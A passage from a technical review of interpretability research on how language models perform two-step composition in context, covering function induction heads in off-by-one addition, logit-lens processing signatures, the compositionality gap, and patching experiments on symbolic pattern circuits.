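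An induction-like head can feed a calculation. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer had to look up the values of variables and add them. It learned a modified induction head that passes the retrieved value to an MLP, which does the addition, instead of copying the value to the output. That head retrieves a number, whereas the one in Gemma seems to retrieve an operation to apply to a number.

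### What happens without the heads

With 16 demonstrations, Gemma answered 86% of off-by-one queries correctly. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary run. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum in 100% of cases. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

Ye and colleagues got the same result, 0% and 100%, when they set the heads' outputs to zero instead of replacing them with outputs from the ordinary run. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on the replacement itself pushing the model towards 6, which it might do because these heads seem to support the ordinary answer in ordinary addition.

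General damage to the model could also cause the fall to 0%, so the perfect score on ordinary addition is more informative. The model lost one step and kept the other, which is hard to explain if a single operation computes a+b+1. The same result could still occur if the model had two complete routes, one for a+b+1 and one for a+b, and the ablation disabled only the first.

Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs from off-by-one prompts to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the 3. The combined effect was to favour 4. They repeated this for each digit from 0 to 9, and the favoured answer changed with the digit. Heads that carried a finished answer, such as 7, would have raised the score of 7 whatever the prompt. "3=" also contains no addition, so a complete route for a+b+1 doesn't explain the result well. The heads seem to carry a change that the model can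 apply to different numbers.

### The "+1" comes in pieces

No single head carries the whole function. The experiment with "2=2, 3=" also included three weaker heads that fell below the 2% threshold in the original search. These are some of the effects when the number in the prompt is 3.

| Head | Main effect | With 3 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 39, head 7 | Raises the next number | 4 goes up |
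| Layer 32, head 1 | Raises all larger digits | 4 to 9 go up |
| Layer 24, head 9 (weaker) | Lowers the number itself | 3 goes down |
| Layer 28, head 6 (weaker) | Lowers the previous number | 2 goes down |

The model outputs 4 because these effects overlap there. Chughtai and colleagues found similar sums of contributions in factual recall, but here all the contributions depend on the number in the prompt. A fixed boost to certain digits couldn't turn 3 into 4 and also 6 into 7, so some part of the model must use the 3 or the 6.

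Several of the heads also change their effects to match the rule when the demonstrations are off by 2, −1 or −2. Head 13 in layer 25 seems to specialise in changes of 2 in either direction, and helps with changes of 1 mostly by making the original number less likely. The head in layer 24 makes the original number less likely under every rule, which helps whenever the ordinary answer is wrong.

Ye and colleagues also checked how much of the behaviour their 18 heads explain, using the faithfulness test from Wang and colleagues. They knocked out the parts of the model outside the circuit and compared the logits of 6 and 7.

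| Setting | Logit of 6 minus logit of 7 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, whole model | 7.17 |
| Off-by-one prompt, whole model | −1.26 |
| Off-by-one prompt, circuit only | 0.56 |

The off-by-one demonstrations move the difference by 8.43, and the circuit alone moves it by 6.61, or 78.4% as much. The last number in the table is positive, so the circuit alone still slightly favors 6 on average. A further search found six more heads that raise the figure to 89%, which is enough to slightly favor 7 (a difference of about −0.3). Two of these six don't fit into any of the three groups. The 18 heads therefore account for most of the shift, but the model needs other heads to reach the right answer.

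Ye and colleagues found all three groups of heads in Llama-3 (8B), Llama-2 (7B) and Mistral (7B) as well as in Gemma, though the consolidation heads were much weaker in Mistral. Ablating the function induction heads returned the Llama and Mistral models to ordinary addition. In Llama-2, these heads' combined effect was closer to "+2" than "+1", which may be why the model scored only 6% on single digits.

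In Llama-2, the ten strongest heads that Todd and colleagues used to build function vectors are in layers 9 to 16, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. This makes sense if the later heads depend on the result of an earlier step, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

### Does the same mechanism handle other tasks?

If the heads supply a general second step, they should also matter when the first step isn't addition. Ye and colleagues ablated the same six heads in Gemma on each of several tasks.

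In shifted multiple choice, the model answers a multiple-choice exam question and then gives the next letter, so A becomes B. The questions come from MMLU subjects where Gemma normally gets about 90% right. In the representative subject, high school government and politics, ablating the six heads reduced accuracy on the shifted task to 12%, and also ablating the three weaker heads reduced it to close to 0%. The model went back to giving the unshifted letter. This is the most convincing transfer because answering a politics question has very little in common with adding two digits, yet the same heads change the result of both.

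The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. For a shift of two (c becomes e), accuracy was 36% without the six heads and fell to 0% without all nine. The three extra heads may matter more for letters than for numbers. So the two tasks share much, but not all, of their mechanism with off-by-one addition. The cipher is also a less demanding test of composition, since its first step is only to copy the letter. Gemma did reasonably well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. A shift of 13 is the well-known ROT13, so the model may have seen it often in training.

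All of these second steps shift the answer along a familiar sequence. The experiments therefore support a reusable mechanism for shifts, but it's an open question whether the same heads would help with other kinds of functions, such as translating a word, giving its opposite or looking up a new fact.

Ye and colleagues discuss work by Halawi and colleagues (2023), who found heads that copy false answers from demonstrations. If function induction heads also help with ciphers, removing such heads to make a model more truthful would take away some legitimate abilities.

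### Base-8 addition

Base 8 is the hardest of the transfer tasks, because the second step depends on the sum. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so a column carries once it reaches eight. For the two-digit sums that Ye and colleagues used, the base-8 answer is the ordinary sum, plus 2 if the last digits add up to eight or more. They tested Gemma on 100 prompts of each of three kinds, with 32 demonstrations.

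| Kind of sum | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Gemma makes the right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits sum to less than 8 | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93% (no change needed) |
| Last digits sum to 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| Last digits sum to 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

Gemma mostly does ordinary addition here, and it also changes the answer in 7% of the cases where it shouldn't. It has picked up something like "sometimes add 2" without learning when to do so. Without the six heads it never changes the answer, so they seem to be responsible for both the correct and incorrect adjustments. But this is weak evidence that the mechanism supports base-8 addition, since the model can hardly do base-8 addition.

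An overall accuracy score would hide this, because many base-8 sums have the same answer as ordinary ones. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found a similar gap on a different task. They gave four larger models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify a rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule incorrectly, for instance by including irrelevant attributes. In both cases, good predictions made the model seem to have learned more than it had, although failing to state a rule isn't quite the same as failing to use it.

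### Where is the 6?

If Gemma solves 3+3 in two steps, it should represent 6 and then change it to 7. Path patching as Ye and colleagues used it can't really test this, because both of their prompts end in "3+3=". Any component that computes 6 should do much the same in both runs, so swapping its output would have little effect. They say they set out to explain the "+1" and not the ordinary addition.

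Under the logit lens, the scores for 6 and 7 were similar in the off-by-one and ordinary prompts up to about layer 25, then began to diverge. In the off-by-one runs, the preference for 6 dropped sharply after layer 38. This fits a model that does ordinary addition first and changes the result late. It is hard to reconcile with the model turning 3+3 into 4+3 at the start, which should affect the scores earlier. However, the 6 in the middle layers might just be the usual answer, which the model has not yet suppressed.

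Other research gives some reason to expect that the model does represent the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary addition in three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line with circles, and manipulate the helices for a and b to get one for a+b. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes similar periodic structure in many language models' representations of numbers. If Gemma represents 6 like this when it reads "3+3=", later layers could apply the "+1" to that representation. But neither paper shows that this happens during off-by-one addition.

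It is also unclear which components turn 6 into 7. The strongest function induction heads are in layer 39 of 42, which leaves few layers for further computation. Ye and colleagues found that MLP blocks matter at some positions and suggest they may carry out the "+1", but studied only the attention heads in detail.

Activation patching could test whether the model uses the sum. One could run Gemma on "7=7, 8=", save the residual stream at the last "=" in a middle layer, and patch it into the same position of the off-by-one prompt that ends in "3+3=". If later layers add 1 to whatever number is represented there, the model should answer 9. Neither prompt has 9 as its correct answer, and the patched activation comes from a prompt with no addition, so a memorised answer or a direct calculation of a+b+1 would be a poor explanation.

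## When does a model skip the intermediate step?

In off-by-one addition, the logit lens shows a preference for 6 until late in the network. For some other tasks it shows no intermediate answer, even when the model gets the final answer right. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models compute the intermediate concept for some tasks and go straight from input to answer for others. They also conclude that the geometry of the model's word vectors predicts fairly well which will happen.

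In some tasks, the model must give the antonym of a word in Spanish, German or French. In others, it must add 10 to a number and double the result, or drop a word's last letter and spell the rest backwards. One of the factual tasks is to give the birth year of a song's artist. For "Heartbreak Hotel", the artist is Elvis Presley and the answer is 1935. Every prompt has ten demonstrations, which show only inputs and final answers. No demonstration shares an input, intermediate concept or answer with the query, so the model can't copy any of these from the demonstrations.

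### Knowing both steps and still failing

A model may know that Elvis Presley recorded "Heartbreak Hotel" and that he was born in 1935, yet fail to go from the song to the year. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = queries with both steps right but the final answer wrong / queries with both steps right

If a model gets both steps right for 100 songs and the birth year right for 40 of them, the gap is 60%. Khandelwal and Pavlick test each step in a separate prompt. From the smallest to the largest model, the gap fell from 72% to 39% in the Llama 3 family and from 74% to 49% in OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each increase in size reduced the gap by less than the one before.

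The gap was also smaller for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is unsurprising, because a model that has written "Elvis Presley" can then use the name as ordinary input. A reasoning model's correct answer is therefore poor evidence about latent intermediate concepts.

The gap also appears when the model doesn't have to infer the rule from demonstrations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts, using questions that spelled out both steps. The models got at least 19 of the 20 right on each single step, but only 11 or 12 on the combined question. A typical error was to answer with the bridge, for example "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, so the model had taken the first step but apparently not the second.

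Newer models are better at answering without writing out the intermediate step. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For the last two, the prompt also listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60%. A model may also have failed because it didn't know one of the facts, so these accuracies don't measure the gap.

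### Processing signatures

To see what happens when the model succeeds, Khandelwal and Pavlick compute what they call a processing signature. For "Heartbreak Hotel", it works like this:

1. Check that the model gets each step and the final answer right.
2. Apply the logit lens at every layer to all the query's tokens ("Heart", "break", "Hotel") and to the few tokens after them that mark where the answer should begin.
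3. At each layer, keep the highest reciprocal rank that the intermediate concept and the final answer each reach at any of these positions.
4. Plot the values from the first layer to the last, and average the curves over many queries for the same task.

Some tasks have two possible intermediates. "Add 10, then double" gives the same result as "double, then add 20", so a model that starts with 7 could compute either 17 or 14 first. For such tasks, the signature follows both intermediates.

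When Llama 3 (3B) gives a Spanish antonym, it shows clear signs of working in two steps, because the intermediate word rises in the ranking before the final answer or together with it. When the model is given a film and correctly produces its director's year of birth, the year appears in the late layers but the director never becomes visible. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct.

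In 82% of individual queries, the peak value for the intermediate was either very low or very high. A faint average signal for a task may therefore come from mixing queries that have a clear intermediate with queries that have none, rather than from the model partly computing the intermediate every time.

For many tasks, the intermediate was clearly visible even in queries where the model knew both steps but got the combination wrong. The model seems to have taken the first step, as with "Denmark", so the failure must come later. This helps explain why accuracy on a task is a poor predictor of how visible the intermediate is. In Llama 3 (3B), the r² between the two is 0.22, one of the higher values among the five models in the table below.

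### When one vector is enough

Why would a model take two steps for antonyms in Spanish but not for films? Khandelwal and Pavlick propose an explanation based on embeddings. A model has an input embedding E(x) for each token, which is the vector that enters the first layer, and an output embedding U(y), which it compares with the final residual stream to give y a score. A task is well fitted by a translation if the same vector v works for nearly every pair:

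E(x) + v ≈ U(g(f(x)))

"Translation" here means a shift by a fixed amount, not translation between languages. Layers add to the residual stream, so a model could solve such a task by adding the same vector v for every query, without needing to look up the intermediate.

A single vector can't take English words to their Spanish antonyms, because the shift it would need to make depends on the word. Going from "hot" to "frío" means moving from the hot end of the scale to the cold end, while going from "cold" to "caliente" means moving the opposite way.

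If the explanation is right, the intermediate should be barely visible in tasks with a good fit. In Llama 3 (3B), the quality of the fit accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the intermediate's visibility across tasks (r² = 0.65). Results are similar in the other models.

| Model | Fit and visibility of the intermediate (r²) | Accuracy and visibility (r²) | Queries with a very low or very high peak |
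|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B) | 0.65 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Llama 3 (3B), instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 79% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 85% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.63 | 0.45 | 77% |

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as a single operation if its trained embeddings represent that relation well, and composes steps only if they don't. "City to capital" could then be as basic to a model as "country to capital", even though a person would define the first in terms of the second.

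The evidence for this idea is a correlation with one data point per task. Tasks with word answers differ in many ways from tasks with years or company names, and any of these differences might affect both the fit and the visibility of the intermediate. The relationship also isn't specific to translations, since the average r² across models was still 0.53 when Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a full linear map instead of a single vector. In Llama 3 (3B), the fit of the second step alone also predicted visibility fairly well (0.51), while the fit of the first step hardly did (0.02). It isn't obvious why the second step should do so well by itself if all that mattered was whether a shift could replace the whole chain.

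The result also depends on the decoder. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with the token identity patchscope. They gave the model a prompt that repeats random tokens in pairs, then inserted the activation they wanted to decode at the last position, in the same layer it came from. The model tends to continue the pattern by outputting the token that the activation encodes. This method uses more of the model's computation than the logit lens does. The signatures were mostly similar, but the r² between fit and visibility fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

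Khandelwal and Pavlick think the logit lens may be better aligned with how the model stores these intermediates. But the lens itself could be producing part of the correlation, because both it and the measure of fit rely on the output embeddings. With both decoders, some tasks show an intermediate and others don't, so that finding is more secure than the explanation for it.

### Patching the two groups

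If the signatures reflect a real difference in processing, changing the intermediate should have a larger effect in queries where it is visible. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick divided the queries into a compositional group, in which the intermediate ranked first or second somewhere in the model, and a direct group, in which it never ranked higher than fifth. They then patched in activations from another task, using only activations in which the other query's intermediate was clearly visible.

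The effects differed clearly between the compositional and direct groups. They were largest for antonyms that the model had to translate, which mostly belong to the compositional group. The earlier "frío" example comes from these results. The effects were smaller for tasks that go from a product to its company's headquarters or chief executive, but they were larger in the compositional group than in the direct one.

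Arithmetic gave a different result. "Add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" share the doubling, which a model could do first. Suppose the patch takes an activation from a run of the first task on the number 7, where the answer is 34, and inserts it into a run of the second task. If the activation carried the doubled 7, the model should add 200 to 14 and answer 214. Instead, the patch mainly made the first run's answer more likely, which is 34 in this example. So the activation may have contained only the final answer, even though an intermediate was clearly visible in it.

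The difference between the groups is evidence that the model uses a visible intermediate more than an invisible one, but it is weaker evidence that the direct group has no intermediate. All the patches went into layer 18, about 70% of the way through the query's tokens, because visible intermediates typically peak there. If queries in the direct group use an intermediate at another layer or position, these patches would have little effect.

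### Absent, or invisible to the lens?

*PatchLens* points out that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token in the logit lens. The director of a film could be an example.

Tasks with people as intermediates may look direct more often than they are, because the lens scores each concept by its first token. For an antonym, that token is usually a whole common word such as "cold". For a director, it may be only a first name that many people share, such as "Steven" or "Christopher". A model could represent Steven Spielberg well enough to find his birth year without making "Steven" more likely, since the task doesn't require it to write his name.

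A memorised link is also less plausible for films than for cities, since few texts mention *Jaws* alongside 1946, the year Spielberg was born. If the model doesn't represent the director at all, it must get the year some other way.

However, the distinction between direct and two-step processing may be less sharp than it sounds. A translation adds the same vector to every input, so anything that separates Beijing from Paris in the output must already have been in the embeddings of Shanghai and Nantes. Those embeddings presumably contain information about the country. If so, the model would use information about China without looking it up or representing it separately, and whether that counts as using an intermediate concept depends partly on how the term is defined.

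The point at which an intermediate becomes decodable may not be very informative either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined chains of facts in which both the first bridge and the final entity could be decoded from Llama 3. In a substantial fraction of cases, the final entity became decodable no later than the first bridge, more often in longer chains. If the model looked up the facts in sequence and the decoder detected each result immediately, the first bridge should become decodable first. So either the model isn't working through the chain in sequence, or the decoder detects some entities long after the model has computed them. In the second case, the model could also use an intermediate that never becomes decodable.

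Finally, a model can have both routes. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-step circuits alongside shortcuts. Even when the intermediate step is visible, the model may still get much of its answer from a direct link.

### Landmarks, parks and companies

Two of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, landmark to capital and national park to capital, closely resemble the puzzles in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*. In that paper, swapping Gemma-2-27B's representation of the country usually changed the answer as predicted. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out landmarks and parks in the capital itself, so the model can't succeed by naming the nearest big city. The studies differ in nearly every other respect.

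| | Khandelwal and Pavlick | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 (3B) | Gemma-2-27B |
| Demonstrations | 10 | 20 |
| Where they look | Residual stream at all the query's tokens | Attention heads at the last token |
| What they can detect | A country in the format of an output word | A country in any format, if those heads carry it |
| Swap that separates the country from the answer | None for these two tasks | Yes |

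The last row matters most. The answer is a capital in both the landmark-to-capital and park-to-capital tasks, so swapping activations between them can't show whether an activation represents the country or the capital. Patching an activation from a query about Banff into a query about the Eiffel Tower should change the answer to Ottawa whether the activation represents Canada or Ottawa.

So the two studies don't conflict, whatever the lens shows for these tasks. If the country appears only weakly in the small model, the model could be taking a direct route or using a less developed version of the mechanism in Gemma, or the lens could be unable to read the format. A strong country signal wouldn't confirm the result from Gemma either, since the model might not use it.

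The task of going from a product to its company's headquarters is the best point of comparison because both studies tested it causally. The patches had some effect in Llama, though less than for antonyms. Hong and colleagues' company swaps also worked in Gemma, but less cleanly than the country swaps. Both results suggest that companies serve as intermediates, but less reliably than the intermediates in each study's best cases.

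We would learn much more by running both methods on one model. For example, we could apply the logit lens to Gemma on the landmark puzzles and check whether the country is visible in the queries where the swap works. If the swap often works when the country isn't visible, many of the Llama queries that look direct may also use the intermediate step.

### Two facts that won't combine

Even a model that retrieves the intermediate may be unable to use it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of facts stored in the weights, where researchers can control exactly what a model has learned.

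Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 chains of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They tested the models on the other 243. The models could recall the single facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

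The order of the layers is one possible cause, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. If the model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay only after passing the layer where it could look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, and the model still failed.

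They then tried to make the intermediate visible. During training, they rewarded the model when the logit lens could read "Hay" at layer 10. This worked for the chains in the training data but didn't carry over to new ones, and it didn't help the model combine facts.

Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts were in the same training document or prompt, and when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly, roughly a third of what it would have scored by always combining the facts it could recall.

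They suggest that the trouble arises because the bridge, Hay, has two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns a representation of Hay that makes it write the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't require the two representations to match, so the second lookup may not work on what the first one produces. A model that reasons in writing avoids this problem because the word it writes becomes an input.

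Similar failures occur in other settings. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used a set of 100,000 individuals and asked models questions such as when someone's friend was born. Models almost always failed on individuals who had never appeared in two-step training questions, even when they had learned both who the friend was and the friend's birthday. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models began to answer two-step questions about birth years only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even then, 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

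### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the mismatch between the two roles directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on abstract facts of the form a → b and b → c. They then took the activation in which the model had just worked out b and inserted it where the model normally reads b as input. If the two representations matched, the model should have gone on to produce c, but it failed completely.

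To fix this, they added the trivial task b → b, which they call the identity bridge, to the training data, so that the model had to repeat each bridge. This made the patch work, and in the simplest setting the models answered nearly all the combined questions correctly, although they had seen none in training. Accuracy declined steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of possible first-step relations from one to nine. Ordinary language models get plenty of practice at repeating words, which may be one reason real facts are easier to combine than invented ones.

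However, the models mostly did not solve the task in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that only adds up a contribution from each input token. It cannot use the result of one lookup in another, yet it behaved much like the full transformers. The next table shows how the one-layer model could succeed. The numbers are invented, and familiar names replace the abstract symbols.

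| Input token | China | France | Beijing | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shanghai" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "country of" | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| "capital of" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The two relations only determine whether the answer is a country or a capital. Beijing scores higher than Paris because the word "Shanghai" gives Beijing 2 points, even though no training example connected them. The task b → b trains the model to favour China when it sees "China", and the fact b → c trains it to favour Beijing, so the two answers become linked. Training tends to find solutions that share as much structure as possible between tasks, so when the model learns that Shanghai goes with China, it also partly links Shanghai to Beijing. Lin and colleagues prove that this is enough for the simplified model to answer correctly when there is one first-step relation and many entities. Without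 b → b, "Shanghai" gives no capital more points than another, and the model fails.

Lin and colleagues show that training on separate facts can create a direct link between words that never appeared together. This weakens an argument from Balesni and colleagues that otherwise looks very strong. They reason that a model could not have memorised a link between a fictional person and the creator of Scala, so a correct answer must come from two-step reasoning. Training could also have linked films directly to birth years, which would explain why the lens detects no director.

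Lin and colleagues see signs of this in larger models too. They fine-tuned language models on single facts, then tested them on prompts that left out the first relation, such as the name of a novel followed by "was born in the city of". When a model learned to answer the full question about the author, the right city also became much more likely after the shortened prompt. The increase was slight for questions the model still got wrong. This fits a direct link from novel to city, but the model could also have treated the prompt as being about the author, who is the only obvious connection between a novel and a birthplace.

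The small models sometimes learned more than the direct link. With stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights, both of which push training towards simpler solutions, the representation of b as an output moved closer to its representation as an input. Accuracy on combined questions also rose, including in the settings with many relations.

### Facts that only the lower layers can use

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) adds a second requirement. In this study, an eight-layer transformer learned 40,000 abstract facts and many two-step combinations of them. 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination during training.

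The model learned to combine facts it hadn't seen together. It could eventually use a fact from the isolated 5% as the first step, but never as the second. The researchers checked the first step by replacing the bridge's representation at layer 5 with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. This ruined the answer early in training but made little difference later, and the model got better at combining facts at about the same time as this change. So the model had learned a representation of the bridge that didn't depend on which fact led to it, much as the country heads in Gemma respond similarly to EPFL and Zurich.

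The second step failed for another reason. When the model answers a single question about b, its lower layers look up c and its upper layers only convert c into an output. In a two-step question, b is not available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up c. They can do this for facts that appeared as second steps in training, but for the isolated facts they have learned only to convert c into an output.

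A looped model, which passes its activations through the same four layers twice, avoids the problem because the second pass can use the same facts as the first. Looping raised accuracy on isolated second steps to 97% when the first fact was ordinary, and to 84% when both facts were isolated. The similarity between the bridge as an intermediate result and the bridge as an input rose from about 0 to 0.81. On real facts from Wikidata, the looped models answered 62% to 79% of such questions correctly.

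### What changes with demonstrations

None of these three studies tests learning from demonstrations. Their questions name both relations, and their hardest cases involve entities or facts that appeared in only a few roles in the model's training data. In the prompt "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," the intermediate concept is China, which appears in many training texts both as an answer and as a subject, so a mismatch between the two roles should be a smaller problem. The studies are more useful as an explanation of how a model could have learned both steps and still fail, and as a warning that success on a new combination doesn't prove the model used both steps.

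When a task is given through demonstrations, the model also has to work out what the steps are, a difficulty that these studies leave out. To test how much this matters, Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" before the demonstrations. A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size than it had without instructions, and Llama 3 (70B) came substantially closer to closing it. So in larger models, a good part of the gap seems to come from failing to recognise the rule rather than from being unable to combine the steps.

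*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* found that showing the intermediate results in the demonstrations may not help a model learn the rule, because the model may not match the examples to the right steps.

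## What do more examples and a larger model change?

Language models usually do better on two-step puzzles when the prompt contains more demonstrations. The weights stay the same, so in one sense the model could already do all the computations involved. The extra demonstrations could bring in attention heads that played no part before, so that the model computes the answer in a new way, or they could give clearer input to heads that were already contributing weakly after one example.

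### The country heads from 2 to 20 demonstrations

Hong and colleagues ran the swaps in Gemma-2-27B on prompts with 20 demonstrations and repeated some of them with fewer. With two demonstrations, patching the pair of heads in layer 24 had little effect. The predicted capital, such as Bern, ranked roughly in the top thousand in 70% of prompts, whereas with 20 demonstrations it ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time.

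Even with very few demonstrations, though, these heads' outputs partly separated the countries. With more demonstrations, outputs for the same country became more alike, and the similarity between different countries fell towards 0.2. So the heads' outputs contain some information about the country before the model makes much use of it. This isn't very surprising, because identifying Shanghai as a city in China doesn't require demonstrations.

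The weak effect with two demonstrations has at least two possible explanations. Both prompts in a swap were short, so the patched activation may have carried only a weak signal for the country. Alternatively, the signal may have been strong enough, but the prompt that received it gave the later layers too little information to identify the task. For example, "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra." also fits the rule "name another city in the same country", and a model that hasn't identified the task as naming capitals won't rank Bern highly, however well the patch works.

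Different heads seem to handle the query and the kind of answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that some heads attend more than others to the demonstrated answers and help the model recognise what kind of answer to give, while others attend more to the query and help it pick the right answer. The heads that help with the kind of answer are significantly deeper, which matches the order in Gemma-2-27B.

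One could tell the two explanations apart by patching activations from a long prompt into a short one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) did this for a simpler task, using a circuit that another team had already mapped.

### Patterns over arbitrary words

In the simpler task, the model completes a pattern such as "dog cup dog. sun key sun. pen hat", where the answer is "pen". This example follows the ABA rule, in which the third word repeats the first, while under the ABB rule the third word repeats the second. The words are random, so associations from training don't help.

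Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama-3-70B solves it. (This is a third team whose first author is called Yang.) With two demonstrations, the model's accuracy was 95%. They propose that it works in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third word of each demonstration attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pick up the position of that word instead of the word itself. At the second "dog", the result is something like "same as the first".
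2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to those third words and predict that "same as the first" comes next.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" attend to the first word of the unfinished pattern, which is "pen", and copy it to the output.

Finding the heads for the first two stages required prompts that separate a word from its role. The prompt above could be paired with "cup dog dog. key sun sun. hat pen", which follows the ABB rule. The answer to both prompts is "pen". The test then uses the same logic as the Bern example. If an activation from the second prompt carries a word, patching it into the first prompt should leave the answer as "pen". If it carries the role "same as the second", the answer should change to "hat", which is wrong for both prompts.

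The patches moved the output towards the predicted word. They worked in early layers at the third words of the demonstrations, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the proposal requires. The experiment used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove almost all the low-scoring heads from the same layers to get that result.

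"Same as the first" is an intermediate concept in a looser sense than China is. The prompt doesn't state it, the model computes it before the answer, and later heads need it to find the answer. But only the last step, from this role to the word, depends on the query. After ABA demonstrations, the induction heads should predict the same role for "pen hat" as for "moon tree", so their output is closer to a task latent. Yang and colleagues found that the heads with large effects in the induction stage are mostly the ones that produce function vectors (r = 0.82), which supports this reading.

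The roles aren't perfectly abstract either. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the particular words.

### From one demonstration to ten

Wessel followed this circuit in Gemma 2 (2B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 3 (4B). These models are much smaller than Llama-3-70B and need more demonstrations, so there is more change to observe. Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one demonstration to 93% with four and 99% with ten.

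In Gemma, mostly the same heads led each stage at every number of demonstrations, but their effects grew with more demonstrations. For ABB, patching the leading induction head shifted the difference between the two logits by 0.9 with one demonstration and by 7.4 with ten. For the leading retrieval head, the shift grew from 1.3 to 7.0. The effects grew fastest between two and four demonstrations, where accuracy also rose most, and no stage appeared suddenly. The measurements used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so this growth doesn't simply reflect the rise in accuracy.

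Llama showed much the same pattern as Gemma, so "amplification" describes both models well, but it describes Qwen only roughly. Averaged over both rules, the effect of Qwen's leading induction head was 2.2 with one demonstration, 3.5 with two and 1.7 with ten. That head was also the only induction head that stayed in the top five throughout. Wessel notes that the effect in Qwen seems to spread over more heads as the number of demonstrations grows.

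### Patching from a long prompt into a short one

The main experiment tests whether the heads would work in a short prompt if they had better input.

1. Run the model on a prompt with ten demonstrations and save the outputs of the circuit's heads.
2. Take a prompt with the same query but only the last of those demonstrations, or none at all.
3. Overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones, and see what the model answers.

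The table shows accuracy on ABA. In the last column, the ten-demonstration prompt follows the same rule as the short prompt but shares no words with it.

| Model | Demonstrations in the short prompt | No patch | All stages patched | Induction heads only, same words | Induction heads only, different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 1 | 17% | 88% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1 | 60% | 95% | 83% | 83% |
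| Qwen 3 (4B) | 1 | 27% | 96% | 83% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0 | 1% | 56% | 31% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0 | 3% | 72% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0 | 0% | 44% | 7% | 1% |

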